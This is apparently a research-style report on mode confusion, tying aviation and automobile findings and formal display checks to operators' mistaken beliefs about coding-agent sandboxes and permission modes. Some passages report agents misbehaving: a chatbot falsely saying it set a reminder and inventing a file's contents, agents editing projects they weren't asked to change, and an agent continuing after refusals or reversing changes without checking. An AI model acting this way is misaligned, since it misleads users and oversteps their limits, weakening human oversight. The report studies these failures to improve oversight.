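The A320's pilots could dial in a descent as either an angle or a vertical speed, and a button on the control panel switched between the two modes. The panel's window showed an angle of 3.3 degrees as "-3.3" and a descent of 3,300 feet per minute as "-33", because it left off the last two zeros of the speed. Labels also showed the mode, but the numbers differed only by a decimal point.

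An aircraft flying at 140 knots covers about 14,200 feet per minute. On a 3.3-degree slope, it descends at 14,200 × tan 3.3°, or about 820 feet per minute. With the same two digits entered in vertical-speed mode, it descends at 3,300 feet per minute, about four times as fast.

If the crew confused the modes, the accident would have unfolded like this:

1. The approach called for a descent of roughly 3.3 degrees, and the pilot dialled in the digits for it.
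2. The panel was in vertical-speed mode, so the autopilot took them as 3,300 feet per minute.
3. The autopilot flew that descent correctly.
4. The crew, who were still lining up with the runway and preparing the aircraft to land, didn't notice how fast they were descending.
5. The aircraft had no ground proximity warning system to alert them, and it hit the ridge about a minute after starting down.

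The French investigators established that the aircraft had descended at about 3,300 feet per minute when it should have descended at about 800, and that the crew didn't correct it. They could not determine with certainty why, but thought it fairly probable that the crew had either confused the two modes or selected the wrong value. They considered a fault in the panel highly unlikely but did not rule it out. They also found that a late change to the approach plan had left the crew with too much to do at once.

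The mode error is a well-supported inference, but the investigators could not know what the pilot believed when he turned the knob. He may have forgotten to change the mode, tried to change it and failed, or dialled in the wrong number.

Airbus later changed the window to show vertical speed with four digits, so the same descent would appear as "-3300". This could help in any of those three cases, because nobody would mistake "-3300" for an angle. It would not have helped if a fault had corrupted the value after the pilot selected it, because the window would still have shown the correct number.

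### What this predicts for people who operate agents

The table applies six causes from this research to the agent settings described earlier. The right-hand column contains predictions, not findings, because none of these studies of editors, cars and aircraft involved an AI agent.

| Cause | Example from earlier research | Predicted error by an agent's operator |
|---|---|---|
| Same input, different effects | "edit" as a word or as four commands | Types a routine clean-up request into the live window, believing it is the test copy |
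| Too many modes | 45% of surveyed pilots said there were modes or features they didn't understand | Learns one or two permission modes and guesses the rest from their names, for example expecting "don't ask" to allow everything |
| Unannounced changes | An autopilot switches mode to protect the airspeed | Relies on a typed limit, such as "don't push", after Claude Code has lost it while condensing the conversation |
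| Weak feedback | Pilots have to combine information from several displays | Sees that the sandbox is on and assumes it also covers the agent's file tools and outside connections |
| Interruption | A driver's plan to turn off for the fish shop fades | Returns from a meeting and treats the live window as the test copy they were using before |
| Inherited settings | An old cruising altitude delays a descent | Opens a colleague's project and doesn't realise that its settings file has replaced their own choice of permission mode |

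The prediction about interruption has the least direct support. Norman's theory implies that an intention can fade while a person is doing something else. Sellen and colleagues interrupted people every few seconds while they edited text, but they did so in every test condition, so their experiment can't show how many errors the interruptions caused.

The comparison is also inexact for inherited settings. The crew with the old cruising altitude had known about the original plan, but an operator who opens a colleague's project may never have seen its settings file and so may have nothing to remember.

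Researchers can use this to tell the two causes apart. Errors caused by interruption should cluster just after operators return to a window and affect people who could have named the mode correctly before they left. Errors caused by inherited settings should appear from the start of a session, among people who never knew the mode.

Operators may also need more than a label showing the current state to notice an unannounced change. *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration*, by Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo (2025), recommends displays that emphasise changes from an established baseline. An operator can't tell from the word "auto" alone that the same project opened in Manual mode last week.

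### Where the comparison with aircraft is weak

Pilots train for a particular aircraft. The pilots Sarter and Woods observed had classroom lessons, computer-based training and simulator sessions, then a four-hour simulator test. Anyone can start using a coding agent without such training. If nearly half of the surveyed pilots still found some modes unclear, untrained operators may well understand less, although the agent's controls may also be simpler.

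Experience may also help an agent's operator less, because agent software can change from one week to the next. After the changes that Cursor and Claude Code made during 2026, an operator with hundreds of hours of practice may be relying on rules that no longer apply. Aircraft software wasn't completely stable either, as the 54 reports of rejected entries show, and even its slight differences caused trouble.

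A bigger difference is that an agent chooses its own actions. An autopilot follows fixed rules, so an engineer who knows its mode, targets and flight conditions can work out what it will do. An agent given the same request twice in the same permission mode may issue different commands, and one might match a deny rule while another with the same effect does not. Even an operator who knows every setting can therefore predict only what the agent is able to do, not which of those actions it will take.

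The time available to notice an error also differs. The Strasbourg crew had about a minute, but they had the instruments in front of them. An agent's operator might be away for an hour while the agent works, and might be supervising several other agents.

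## A formal check of whether a display distinguishes enough states

A designer could have found the fault in Degani's cruise control without putting anyone in the car. Andre and Degani divide the car's speed control into five levels, from fully manual to fully automatic, and list every way of moving between them. The return to automatic control that surprised Degani is the only change that happens without an action by the driver, and the switches gave no sign that it was coming.

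Degani and Michael Heymann, a computer scientist at the Technion in Israel, developed this kind of inspection into a general method. It tests whether an operator who reads the display correctly and understands the machine as the manual describes it could still be wrong about something important.

### Comparing the machine with the operator's picture of it

Heymann and Degani, in *On abstractions and simplifications in the design of human-automation interfaces*, start from four descriptions:

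- the machine, as a list of states and the events that move it from one to another
- the task, as a grouping of those states into classes that the operator must tell apart
- the interface, as the events and displays that the operator can observe
- the user model, which is the simplified picture of the machine that an operator would get from the manual, training and display.

The analyst then runs the machine and the user model side by side. Each combined state pairs the machine's actual state with the state the operator would believe it is in. Starting from the first pair, the analyst follows every event the machine allows and looks for pairs in which the two states do not match.

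In an error state, the operator places the machine in the wrong class, for example by believing that an agent is confined when it can reach the live database. In a blocking state, the machine can make a change that the interface reports but the user model doesn't include, such as a switch to a mode that isn't in the manual. In an augmenting state, the user model includes a change that the machine can't make. For example, an operator might expect to turn the sandbox on during a session when the product only allows it at the start.

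*A Bisimulation-Based Approach to the Analysis of Human-Computer Interaction* (Combéfis and Pecheur, 2009) treats commands and observations differently. The commands the operator believes are available must exactly match those the machine accepts. The user model must include every observation that can occur, but it may also include some that never do, because expecting something that never happens isn't always harmful.

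Heymann and Degani demonstrate their method on a vehicle transmission with three speeds, low, medium and high, which the driver changes with a lever. Within each speed, the transmission also shifts by itself between internal settings, giving eight states. Pushing the lever up from low-1 or low-2 shifts the transmission to medium, but from low-3 it shifts to high. A driver who sees only "low" on the display therefore can't predict which speed pushing the lever up will select.

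Splitting "low" into two labels still leaves an error state, which the check reaches after two events. First, the transmission shifts from low-1 to low-2, and the display changes to the second label. The driver has learned that this label means the next push leads to high, but when the driver pushes the lever, the transmission shifts to medium.

Heymann and Degani also give a procedure for finding the smallest adequate set of displays, so designers don't have to guess and check. Two states need different displays if they belong to different classes, or if the same event takes them to states that need different displays. The analyst marks every pair of states in different classes, then keeps applying the second condition until it adds no new marks.

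In the transmission, low-3 separates from the other two low states first, because the same push leads to a different speed. Low-1 and low-2 then separate from each other, because one automatic shift turns low-1 into low-2 and low-2 into low-3, which are already separate. Nothing separates the two medium states or the three high ones. The driver therefore needs five distinct indications, three for low and one each for medium and high.

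### Searching for mismatches by computer

Following every event by hand is slow and easy to get wrong. In model checking, a program instead explores every reachable state of a finite model and reports any sequence of events that breaks a stated rule. Rushby (2002), in *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*, applied this method to an incident from a NASA simulator study of 22 airline crews.

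In that incident, the captain armed "altitude capture", which should have stopped the climb at 5,000 feet. As the aircraft neared that altitude, the autopilot switched itself to a levelling-off mode and disarmed the capture. A tenth of a second later, the captain adjusted the rate of climb, which returned the autopilot to an ordinary climb with no altitude limit. The aircraft passed 5,000 feet at about 4,000 feet per minute before levelling off at about 5,500. The captain said, "Oops, it didn't arm."

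Rushby described the autopilot with two variables, its climb mode and whether capture was armed. He described the pilot's picture of it more simply, with capture staying on until the aircraft reaches the chosen altitude or the pilot turns it off. The rule was that the autopilot and the pilot's picture must agree on whether the aircraft was set to level off. In 0.24 seconds, the program found a three-event sequence that broke the rule and matched the incident.

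Two other researchers, Leveson and Palmer, had found the same fault by hand and suggested keeping capture armed until the aircraft was level. When Rushby added their repair to his model, the program found a new mismatch. If the pilot selected "altitude hold" during the climb, the autopilot would now disarm capture, but the pilot would think it was still armed. He fixed that, and the program found another mismatch, involving a second press of the capture button. After one more change, the program searched all seven reachable states and found no mismatch.

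Rushby says he doesn't know whether his model matches the real autopilot, so the results aren't evidence about that aircraft. But they show that a sensible repair can create a new surprise, and that a computer can find it in less than a second. Such a fast check could be useful for agent software, which companies change often. Rushby also proposes checking an instruction manual against the machine, or a user model learned on one aircraft against another. The same comparison could show where an operator's habits from Claude Code would fail in Codex.

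The method has since moved beyond small examples. Combéfis, Giannakopoulou and Pecheur applied a related framework to a realistic autopilot model, and they draw on that experience in *State Event Models for the Formal Analysis of Human-Machine Interactions*.

### An agent with eight states

An example agent has three settings. It either asks before each action or acts without asking. Its commands run either in a sandbox or directly on the host, which here is the operator's own machine. It holds the address and password of either the test copy or the live system. Two choices for each setting give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 states.

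Assume that the sandbox blocks access to the host and the network, so a sandboxed command can't reach the operator's files or any database. Assume also that nobody changes the settings during the session.

| State | Before an action | Commands run in | Database | What the agent can damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Asks | Sandbox | Test | Nothing outside the sandbox |
| 2 | Asks | Sandbox | Live | Nothing outside the sandbox |
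| 3 | Asks | Host | Test | The operator's machine |
| 4 | Asks | Host | Live | The operator's machine and the live system |
| 5 | Acts | Sandbox | Test | Nothing outside the sandbox |
| 6 | Acts | Sandbox | Live | Nothing outside the sandbox |
| 7 | Acts | Host | Test | The operator's machine |
| 8 | Acts | Host | Live | The operator's machine and the live system |

The table doesn't count damage to the test copy, because it is disposable.

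A display that shows only "ask" or "act" divides the eight states into two groups of four. When it shows "act", the agent could be in state 5, where the operator can safely go to lunch, or in state 8, where the agent could delete the order history while the operator is away.

To judge the consequences, the operator needs to know whether the agent will ask and which of three levels of damage is possible. That gives six combinations, so the display must distinguish six groups of states. States 1 and 2 can share a label, and so can 5 and 6, because a sandboxed agent can't use the live password.

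Suppose that when the sandbox blocks a command, the agent can retry it outside. The retry runs on the host with whatever password the agent holds. A procedure called partition refinement starts with the coarsest grouping of states that could work and splits a group only when necessary.

1. Group the states by whether the agent asks and what it can damage. This gives {1, 2}, {3}, {4}, {5, 6}, {7} and {8}.
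2. Look for an event that takes two members of one group to different groups. Without retries there is none, so the procedure stops at six.
3. Add the retry. It takes state 1 to state 3, where only the operator's machine is at risk, but it takes state 2 to state 4, where the live system is too. The group {1, 2} must split.
4. The retry also takes state 5 to state 7 and state 6 to state 8, so {5, 6} must split as well.
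5. Every group now contains one state. Nothing is left to split, and the display must distinguish all eight.

The example leaves out the return to the sandbox after the retry. Including it wouldn't reduce the number of groups, because an extra event can split groups but can't merge them.

Before the change, the display could omit the database's name whenever the sandbox was on. Now it must always show the name then, because a single failed command could make it possible for a sandboxed agent with the live password to use it. A "sandbox on" label is accurate in both states 5 and 6, but it no longer gives the operator enough information to decide whether to leave.

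A prompt that names the database could reduce the number of groups to seven. Combéfis and Pecheur accept uncertainty if a distinct observation resolves it before it affects the operator's control. In states 1 and 2, the agent asks before it retries, so those two states can share a label until the prompt appears. States 5 and 6 still need separate labels, because the agent retries there without asking.

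### How an exception adds to the display

The retry adds a way out of the sandbox without changing the three settings or their values. The operator now needs more information, which a designer who counts settings would miss.

An exception requires another label on the display only when it creates different consequences for states that previously shared a label. If the only command allowed outside the sandbox prints the date, for example, states 1 and 2 still have the same consequences and can share a label.

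Some products have an exception like the one in the example. In Cursor's Auto-review mode, if a sandbox restriction makes a command fail, the agent can rerun the command outside the sandbox after a classifier has reviewed it. The review may make harm less likely, but Cursor acknowledges that the classifier can allow a call the operator would have blocked. The transition out of the sandbox therefore stays in the formal model, and the two states remain different.

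A designer can add a label or remove the exception, as Anthropic does with Claude Code's stricter sandbox setting. In the example, removing the exception brings the requirement back to six groups and gives the operator one less thing to monitor. But some legitimate commands will then fail, and the operator must run them personally or widen the sandbox. If that happens several times an hour, the operator may turn the sandbox off, which is worse than keeping the exception.

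OpenAI similarly advises Codex operators who need a broader or narrower boundary to change the default sandbox mode and approval policy rather than rely on one-off exceptions. For a workflow that does need an exception, OpenAI suggests a rule limited to commands with a particular prefix. In the example, a narrow rule is better because it is easier to check whether any command it permits can reach the database.

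The designer could also keep the live password out of every sandboxed session. This removes states 2 and 6, and the remaining six all have different consequences. The display then needs no extra label when the agent can retry commands outside the sandbox, because a retry can reach only the test copy.

If the exception stays, the operator needs to know about it. Jalaeian and colleagues recommend that a display show both the current mode and the conditions under which the system will change mode. A display that showed "Sandbox on, retries allowed" would follow that advice and warn the operator that the sandbox isn't a complete barrier, but the operator would still need the database's name to know what a retry could damage.

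### Attention, judgement and open-ended tools

A display that fails the check has a serious fault because it looks the same in two states with different consequences. Even an attentive, well-trained operator can tell those states apart only by remembering how the session began or by looking elsewhere. Passing is weaker evidence that a display is good, because the check doesn't test whether operators will notice or understand the differences. For example, a display that showed the eight states as the digits 1 to 8 in small grey type would pass.

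Heymann and Degani's method doesn't cover colours, icons or layout, and they concede that the smallest correct set of displays may not be intuitive. Rushby likewise says that his approach doesn't cover problems of attention or of recalling the right user model. He did test a forgetful pilot by adding an event that reversed the pilot's belief about whether capture was on, and the program found many mismatches. When Rushby added a light that showed when capture was armed, the mismatches no longer affected the pilot's actions, but he assumed that the pilot looked at the light before every action. Only experiments with people can show how often they actually look at it.

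The result also depends on which consequences the analyst decides to separate, because the procedure can't reveal a distinction that the analyst left out. The example treats the test copy as worthless. If the copy held the only record of a month's work, damage to it would matter, and states 3 and 7 would need a warning of their own.

A formal check can work even when the agent is unpredictable. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of ways to specify and verify agents, describes formal models that treat the language model as a source of arbitrary choices. The checker explores every choice the formal model allows, so it doesn't have to predict which command the agent will run.

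The check needs a finite list of states, and credentials make that list hard to write. Each additional credential that an agent might hold doubles the number of states, so ten of them would turn eight states into 8,192. A computer can easily handle that many, and Rushby describes searches of tens of millions of states as routine. But an operator can't learn thousands of labels, so the designer has to group the states by consequence, for instance by whether any credential opens a live system. This requires someone to know what each credential opens. If the agent finds a forgotten key in an old settings file, it enters a state that isn't in the model, and a display that passed the check may be wrong.

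Tools that change over time cause a similar problem. *Anumati* (2026) presents a protocol for recording an agent's consent to the policies of other agents it calls, and uses a model checker to test the protocol's seven-state consent process. All nine required properties held in an exhaustive search, but the search was limited to three policy updates, two capability changes and four recorded events per period of consent. It therefore does not show that the properties hold after a fourth policy update. Similarly, an operator who connects a new tool mid-session may take the agent outside the states that the designer checked.

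## What operators believe about confinement, and how belief changes their care

A display that passes the formal check helps only the operators who look at it. The others rely on what they already believe the agent can reach, which they infer from its visible output, its past behaviour, its name and their own instructions to it.

Between June and August 2026, Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners about these beliefs. All 18 used agents, and 12 used Claude Code. The researchers then turned the recurring answers into a survey, which 115 practitioners completed. Eight of the 115 had never noticed an agent ask for permission, so only the other 107 answered the questions on permissions.

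### What operators go by

Most interviewees judged an agent by what they could see of its work. One claimed to understand "only observable things", and another stepped in whenever the agent reported a change without showing it. In the survey, 73.9% reviewed the agent's changes by hand and 67.0% checked its logs or displayed reasoning.

These records show what the agent did, but not what it could have done. If an agent edits three files in the project folder, the list of changes looks the same whether a sandbox confined it to that folder or it had no reason to leave.

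Even so, 73.0% of the 115 respondents said they fully understood the agent's behaviour, while 62.6% doubted actions that agents claimed to be taking. At least 41 people must have given both answers. Someone can understand how an agent works and still distrust its reports, so the two answers don't necessarily conflict. But almost half of the interviewees, who had to explain themselves instead of picking an option, described their understanding as partial or absent. Salerno and colleagues also caution that people usually overestimate their own understanding.

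Visible output may be least useful for catching the most serious failures. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) asked 73 experienced users to rate descriptions of agents behaving in ways their users didn't expect. The participants thought the failures they rated most severe were also the hardest to notice.

Operators also gain confidence from an agent's past behaviour. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 31.8% of respondents watched an agent less closely once it had proved reliable, and 33.6% had become less careful about permission requests over time. A good record is evidence of how an agent chooses to act, but it doesn't establish what the agent is able to do, so an agent that has never touched the live database may still have the password.

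Operators also rely on the limits they set themselves, and 50.5% said they constrained the agent in advance. The software enforces some of these limits through settings, but others are only requests. One interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, but it changed others too. Another interviewee refused several of Codex's requests. Codex then stopped asking but kept working, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether it was still respecting the refusals.

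Reputation also matters, because 57.0% were more likely to grant a request if they trusted the tool or its vendor. Salerno and colleagues didn't test the effect of product names, but other researchers have tested it for cars and web browsers.

### How belief in a sandbox lowers care

Of the respondents, 82.2% were more willing to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment, and 81.3% were more willing when the access was clearly bounded. Three interviewees said they paid less attention in a controlled environment, and a fourth was more cautious outside one. One survey respondent wanted to restrict agents to selected folders and tools to avoid having to pay attention constantly.

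If the boundary is real, operators can reasonably save their limited attention by checking a confined agent less closely. Only 47.7% of respondents said they read permission requests carefully, while 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default.

Operators who wrongly believe an agent is confined can approve harmful commands without reading them. Suppose an operator believes that an agent is in a sandbox with no route to the live database, and a prompt appears for a command that deletes rows. They click yes because they think the agent can't reach anything of value. Had they known it was unconfined, they would probably have read the command, since 76.6% of respondents said they checked requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully. A real sandbox would have made the approval harmless, but without one, reading the command was the last chance to prevent the deletion.

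The numbers in this example are invented to illustrate how much this could matter. Suppose an operator carefully reads 80% of prompts when they think the agent is unconfined and 30% when they think it is sandboxed, and careful reading always catches a harmful command. The table shows what happens to the harmful commands.

| Actual state | Operator's belief | Harmful commands approved | Harmful commands that do damage outside a sandbox |
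|---|---|---|---|
| Sandboxed | Sandboxed | 70% | None |
| Unconfined | Unconfined | 20% | 20% |
| Unconfined | Sandboxed | 70% | 70% |

In this example, an operator with the false belief lets through three and a half times as many harmful commands as one with the correct belief, although the agent behaves identically. The false belief also tends to last, because an operator who skims the prompts is less likely to notice the server address that would reveal the mistake.

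This is an inference from stated preferences, since Salerno and colleagues didn't watch anyone approve a request. The 82.2% figure describes people's willingness to say yes, not how carefully they read, and the evidence on attention comes from a handful of interviewees. The researchers recruited volunteers through professional contacts, social media and word of mouth, so people with strong views on permissions may be over-represented.

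Not every operator relaxes when an agent is confined. One interviewee, whose agent asked to delete the C drive while running in a confined environment, questions deletion requests and prefers to carry out the justified ones by hand. An alarming enough request may therefore get an operator's attention even in a sandbox.

*Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System* (Singer and Jenness, 2020) describes a similar effect in a German driving simulator experiment. Körber, Baseler and Bengler gave people introductory material that either raised or lowered their trust in an automated car. The people with raised trust spent more time looking away from the road and were less likely to intervene when the automation behaved questionably. In an emergency, they took over more slowly and crashed more often. Körber and colleagues changed only the introduction,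 so this is good evidence that belief can lower care, though the experiment tested drivers rather than operators of AI agents.

### What people assumed a programming chatbot could do

Surveys depend on people describing their own beliefs accurately. In *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants*, O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues (2025) instead looked for signs of mistaken beliefs in real conversations. They used WildChat, a public collection of about a million exchanges with a free chatbot that ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models in 2023 and 2024. The chatbot could only read and write text, so a request that assumed it could access the web, run code or open files on the user's computer suggested a misconception.

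The researchers started with 11,429 English-language conversations that contained Python code. Language models screened these for eight kinds of mistaken assumption, and the researchers checked the remaining candidates by hand. Of the 754 conversations in the final set, 450 contained at least one such assumption. Users expected web access in 221 of them and code execution in 84, and in 7 they expected the chatbot to act on their own machine.

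One of those seven users asked the chatbot to copy some code to the clipboard. Another asked for a reminder to call someone in two days, and the chatbot replied that it had set one. A third asked to see a log file whose location was a placeholder from the chatbot's example. The chatbot explained this at first, but when the user kept asking, it made up the file's contents.

As these cases suggest, users couldn't rely on the chatbot to correct them. It explicitly refused in only 30.7% of the 450 conversations. The rate was 62.9% when users wanted a picture or other non-text output, but 25.3% when they wanted it to read the web.

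Misconceptions that led to fewer refusals also recurred more often. Of the 144 users who assumed web access, 26 did so in more than one conversation, while none of the 62 who asked for pictures or other non-text output did. One possible explanation is that users notice a missing picture but can mistake an invented summary of a web page for a real one. Another, which O'Brien and colleagues point out, is that people who saw their request fail may have stopped using the chatbot.

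A sandbox sometimes blocks a command and produces an error, but if it is off, the command succeeds and the agent appears to be doing its job. An operator who wrongly believes the sandbox is on could therefore work for months without seeing anything to contradict that belief.

Operators who once understood a system's limits may forget them. Singer and Jenness cite a study in which 15 people drove with adaptive cruise control ten times over two months. The drivers tended to forget limits they had learned about in training if they never encountered them on the road.

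O'Brien and colleagues inferred users' beliefs from their requests, but some users may have been testing the chatbot. The counts are minimums because the screening may have missed cases. Seven conversations are also too few to show how common beliefs about local files are.

These users overestimated what a chatbot with no tools could reach. An operator who wrongly believes an agent is sandboxed underestimates its reach, which is the error that endangers a live database. The conversations show that people can't reliably work out a system's reach by talking to it, but they don't show whether agent operators usually overestimate or underestimate it.

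### What drivers think "Autopilot" permits

Carmakers sell systems that steer and control speed but still need an attentive driver. In *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (2019), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research organisation, reports asking more than 2,000 drivers about five of these systems and telling them only the names. Of those asked about Tesla's "Autopilot", 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with 33% or less for each of the other names.

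These beliefs didn't match how the systems worked. Autopilot and three of the other systems warned drivers who took their hands off the wheel. The fifth, Cadillac's "Super Cruise", used a camera to check that the driver was looking ahead. Some participants had probably heard of Autopilot, so the survey measured the effect of its reputation as well as its name. *What's In A Name?* (2018) reports a separate survey by the American motoring organisation AAA, in which 40% of Americans expected systems with names like Autopilot, ProPILOT or Pilot Assist to drive the car by themselves.

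Among people who use these systems, the name seems to matter less. IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (2022) surveyed about 600 regular users. Of the Super Cruise users, 53% were comfortable treating their car as fully self-driving, compared with 42% for Autopilot and 12% for Nissan's ProPILOT Assist. Super Cruise ranked highest even though its name had misled fewer people in the earlier survey. It lets drivers take their hands off the wheel for long periods, and its television advertisements showed drivers clapping along to a song. The three groups of owners also differed in age and sex, so the survey can't isolate the effect of any one factor.

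Singer and Jenness came closer with an experiment. They recruited 90 drivers who had never used such a system and put them all in the same Cadillac with its branding hidden. Half learned about "AutonoDrive" from material that stressed what the system could do, and the other half learned about "DriveAssist" from material that stressed its limits and the driver's responsibility. Both versions contained the same basic safety information. Each person then answered questions before and after driving about 31 miles.

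All but two of the 90 participants knew before the drive that they had to keep watching the road. After the drive, 84% of the DriveAssist group knew that the system couldn't detect cars to the sides, but only 44% of the AutonoDrive group did, although the training material had told both groups. The AutonoDrive group also kept their hands off the wheel for 88% of the time, compared with 77% for the DriveAssist group. The system allowed this, so it is a sign of confidence rather than rule-breaking.

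When the system handed back control without warning, 23% of the AutonoDrive group took more than five seconds to respond, compared with 6% of the DriveAssist group. But the researchers' statistical test, which used a four-second limit, found no significant difference. The experiment changed both the name and the emphasis, so it can't show the effect of the name alone.

Driving the car made some beliefs less accurate. Before the drive, 27% of the DriveAssist group wrongly expected the system to slow down for a tight curve if the set speed was too high, and afterwards 62% did. A smooth trip had made them more confident that the system could handle a situation it couldn't, much as a good record can make an operator more confident in an agent's confinement.

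The more worrying result for agents is that people who knew the correct general rule still made specific errors. An operator may know that they are responsible for what the agent does and still misjudge what its sandbox covers.

Regulators can act against a misleading name. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) ruled in December 2025 that Tesla's use of "Autopilot" broke state law. Tesla has since stopped using the term in its California marketing, according to the DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026).

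### What people think private browsing hides

A web browser's private mode is a closer match for a sandbox, because its protection is mostly limited to the user's own machine. The browser doesn't keep the session's history, but websites, employers and internet providers can still see the activity.

In *Your Secrets Are Safe*, Wu, Gupta and colleagues (2018) tested whether browsers' explanations make this clear. They showed 460 people the opening page of a private window in an imaginary browser called Onyx. Each person saw one of 13 texts. Twelve came from real browsers, and the thirteenth was a deliberately vague control that promised to protect the user's privacy. Participants then predicted what would happen in 20 situations.

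They did well on what happens on the user's own computer. About 95% knew that the history menu wouldn't list the pages visited, and 97% knew that downloaded files would stay on the machine. They did much worse on what other people's computers record:

- 56.3% thought that Google couldn't link searches to a user who was logged in to a Google account
- 40.2% thought that websites couldn't estimate the user's location
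- 37.0% thought that an employer couldn't track browsing on its own network.

On the first of these, 144 people reasoned that private mode doesn't save search history. They had confused the history the browser keeps with the history Google keeps. An operator would be making the same mistake by assuming that a sandbox that protects the laptop also protects the cloud account.

People use private mode for activity that others can record. *Away From Prying Eyes*, which draws on 167,128 observed browsing sessions, lists logging in to a service and searching among the mode's most common uses. Participants made proportionally more searches on sensitive topics in private mode than in normal browsing. This doesn't show that a false belief caused the searches, since hiding them from others in the household is a good reason to use the mode.

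The explanations helped very little. Of the 14 situations with the same correct answer in every browser, people who saw the vague control got 10.4 right on average. Two texts, both from the desktop version of Google's Chrome, raised the average significantly, to 11.1 and 11.3. Even with these, people made only about a fifth to a quarter fewer errors than with the control.

Both Chrome texts name parties who can still see the user's activity, including employers and internet providers, but so do the desktop texts from Firefox and Brave, which didn't score significantly better than the control. According to a University of Chicago account of the study, the researchers credited Chrome's two lists of what the mode does and doesn't do. The lists can't be the whole explanation, because Chrome's older text made the same points in ordinary sentences and scored slightly higher.

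The test also made understanding easier, because Wu and colleagues told people to read the text and let them reopen it while they answered. An operator who starts a sandboxed session to do some work has less reason to read a notice about what the sandbox leaves exposed. The notice should still name the gaps, such as the agent's file tools and any password for a live system, but Chrome's results suggest that many operators who read it would still believe they were protected.

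## When the displayed permission state differs from the enforced one

An operator can read a permission display correctly and still be wrong about what the agent can do, because the software enforces something else. A status bar may show "plan" while the agent can edit files, or a menu may show "full access" while the software blocks the agent from deleting a file. Careful operators make this error as easily as careless ones. In Wu and colleagues' browser study, by contrast, the notices were accurate and people misread them. Most of the evidence on mismatched displays comes from users' public problem reports, which show how the mismatches arise but not how common they are.

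### Thirty episodes from public problem reports

The most detailed collection is Yan's set of 30 episodes involving Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. In 17 of them, the control worked but the person couldn't see what it covered. Only 3 involved a broken control. In 23 episodes, people could point to specific grounds for what they believed, such as a control they had configured or the agent's past behaviour. In the largest group, 12 episodes, they relied on what the product's documentation or interface had led them to expect.

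One Claude Code user kept safety rules in files inside the project's subfolders, which is a documented feature. The rules loaded only when the agent opened a file with its dedicated reading tool. In auto mode, the agent had instructions to prefer shell commands, so it edited files without loading the rules. One command wrote an invisible character into a text file. The user noticed days later, after the corrupted file had reached version control and the backups, so restoring from a backup brought the corruption back.

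A Codex user set a filter to hide certain environment variables, which are named values, often including passwords, that programs can read. The user had understood the filter correctly, but it failed because Codex also kept a saved snapshot of the shell, and loading it restored a variable that the filter had removed. Nobody reported a leak outside the machine, so this did less harm than the subfolder rules, even though those rules worked as designed.

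Sixteen people noticed a problem only after damage, 9 noticed during the action, and 5 noticed afterwards but before further effects. Stepping in contained the problem fully in only 6 episodes. One Gemini CLI user typed "STOP" when the agent began making edits nobody had requested. The agent stopped editing, then ran a command to undo its changes without checking for unsaved work.

Yan's counts can't show how often such failures happen or which product is worst. A script ranked 1,161 candidate reports, and Yan made decisions on only 106 of them. The 30 episodes come from only 24 separate faults, and new faults were still turning up in the last batch. Yan was the only coder and didn't carry out a planned check of the coding's consistency. The evidence for the causes also varies. Twelve of the episodes rest on the reporter's word, 14 were reproduced by another person or in a controlled comparison,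 3 were confirmed in source code, and 1 was confirmed by a maintainer of the product.

### Plan mode with bypass available

Suppose two terminals both show "plan mode on" in Claude Code's status bar. The operator started the first normally and the second with a launch option that makes bypass-permissions mode available later without switching it on.

In each terminal, the agent tries to edit a file while it is still planning. Claude Code blocks the edit in the first terminal until the operator approves the plan, but allows it without a prompt in the second, where bypass is available. The classifier or the operator normally reviews shell commands during planning, but neither does in the second terminal. Anthropic still tells the model to plan without editing, and a few protections remain, such as deny rules and prompts before the agent deletes the home folder.

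Anthropic documents this behaviour, so it isn't a software fault. But the formal check described earlier would catch it, because one label covers two states with different consequences. To tell them apart, the operator has to remember how the session began, perhaps hours ago. The operator may never have typed the launch option, because a personal settings file or the organisation's settings can also make bypass available. Claude Code warns about bypass the first time, but not in later sessions once the operator has accepted the warning.

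Many sessions are open to this confusion. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass-permissions mode. If someone in such a terminal session presses Shift+Tab to switch to plan mode for more caution, the terminal displays the plan mode label, but plan mode's block isn't enforced. Anthropic's figure doesn't show how many people do this.

The interface's one clue is the approval prompt, which offers to switch to "BYPASS PERMISSIONS" when the plan is ready. By then, any edits the agent made while planning have already happened. In the VS Code extension's chat panel, plan mode keeps its blocks even when bypass is available, so an operator who learned the mode there would expect the terminal to behave the same way.

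### Hidden overrides

In Codex's desktop program, some users chose full access and set approval to "never", which should let the agent do almost anything the operator's account can do. Codex still refused deletions that they had authorised. Its behaviour varied between conversations, and one user who took the program apart found that it followed a separately saved mode instead of the setting on the screen. Yan classes this as unclear enforcement because Codex enforced a limit that users could not see.

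*Codex Desktop Full access enabled*, a discussion that began on OpenAI's user forum in May 2026, describes a similar case. A user had turned on full access, restarted the program and opened a new chat, but Codex's saved record for that chat still showed network access as off. Some trusted commands could reach GitHub anyway, which made network access look partly enabled. A later reply suggested that the user's network setting might be in the wrong part of the settings file, so the user may have caused some of the trouble. It also warned that existing automations can keep their saved permissions after the visible setting changes.

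Codex's saved mode left the agent with fewer permissions than it appeared to have. A feature can also remove protection that the operator believes is on. In one of Yan's cases, Claude Code's demo mode, which is meant for screen sharing, switched off the user's hooks and project permissions for three days, and the tool's own diagnostic found nothing wrong.

SynapseAI's *IS_DEMO env var suppresses workspace trust prompt without granting trust*, a repost of a Claude Code problem report, describes how this could happen. When Claude Code opens a project, it asks whether the operator trusts the project, and the project's hooks don't run until the operator agrees. The demo setting hides this prompt without granting trust, so the hooks stay off. Restarting doesn't help, because the setting hides the prompt again. This fault may explain Yan's case, but nothing confirms the link.

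### Cursor users whose label and agent disagreed

Cursor's chat modes are separate from its run modes. In Agent mode the agent can edit files, in Ask mode it can only read and answer, and in Plan mode it prepares a plan for the user to approve. The cases below are individual users' reports from Cursor's forum.

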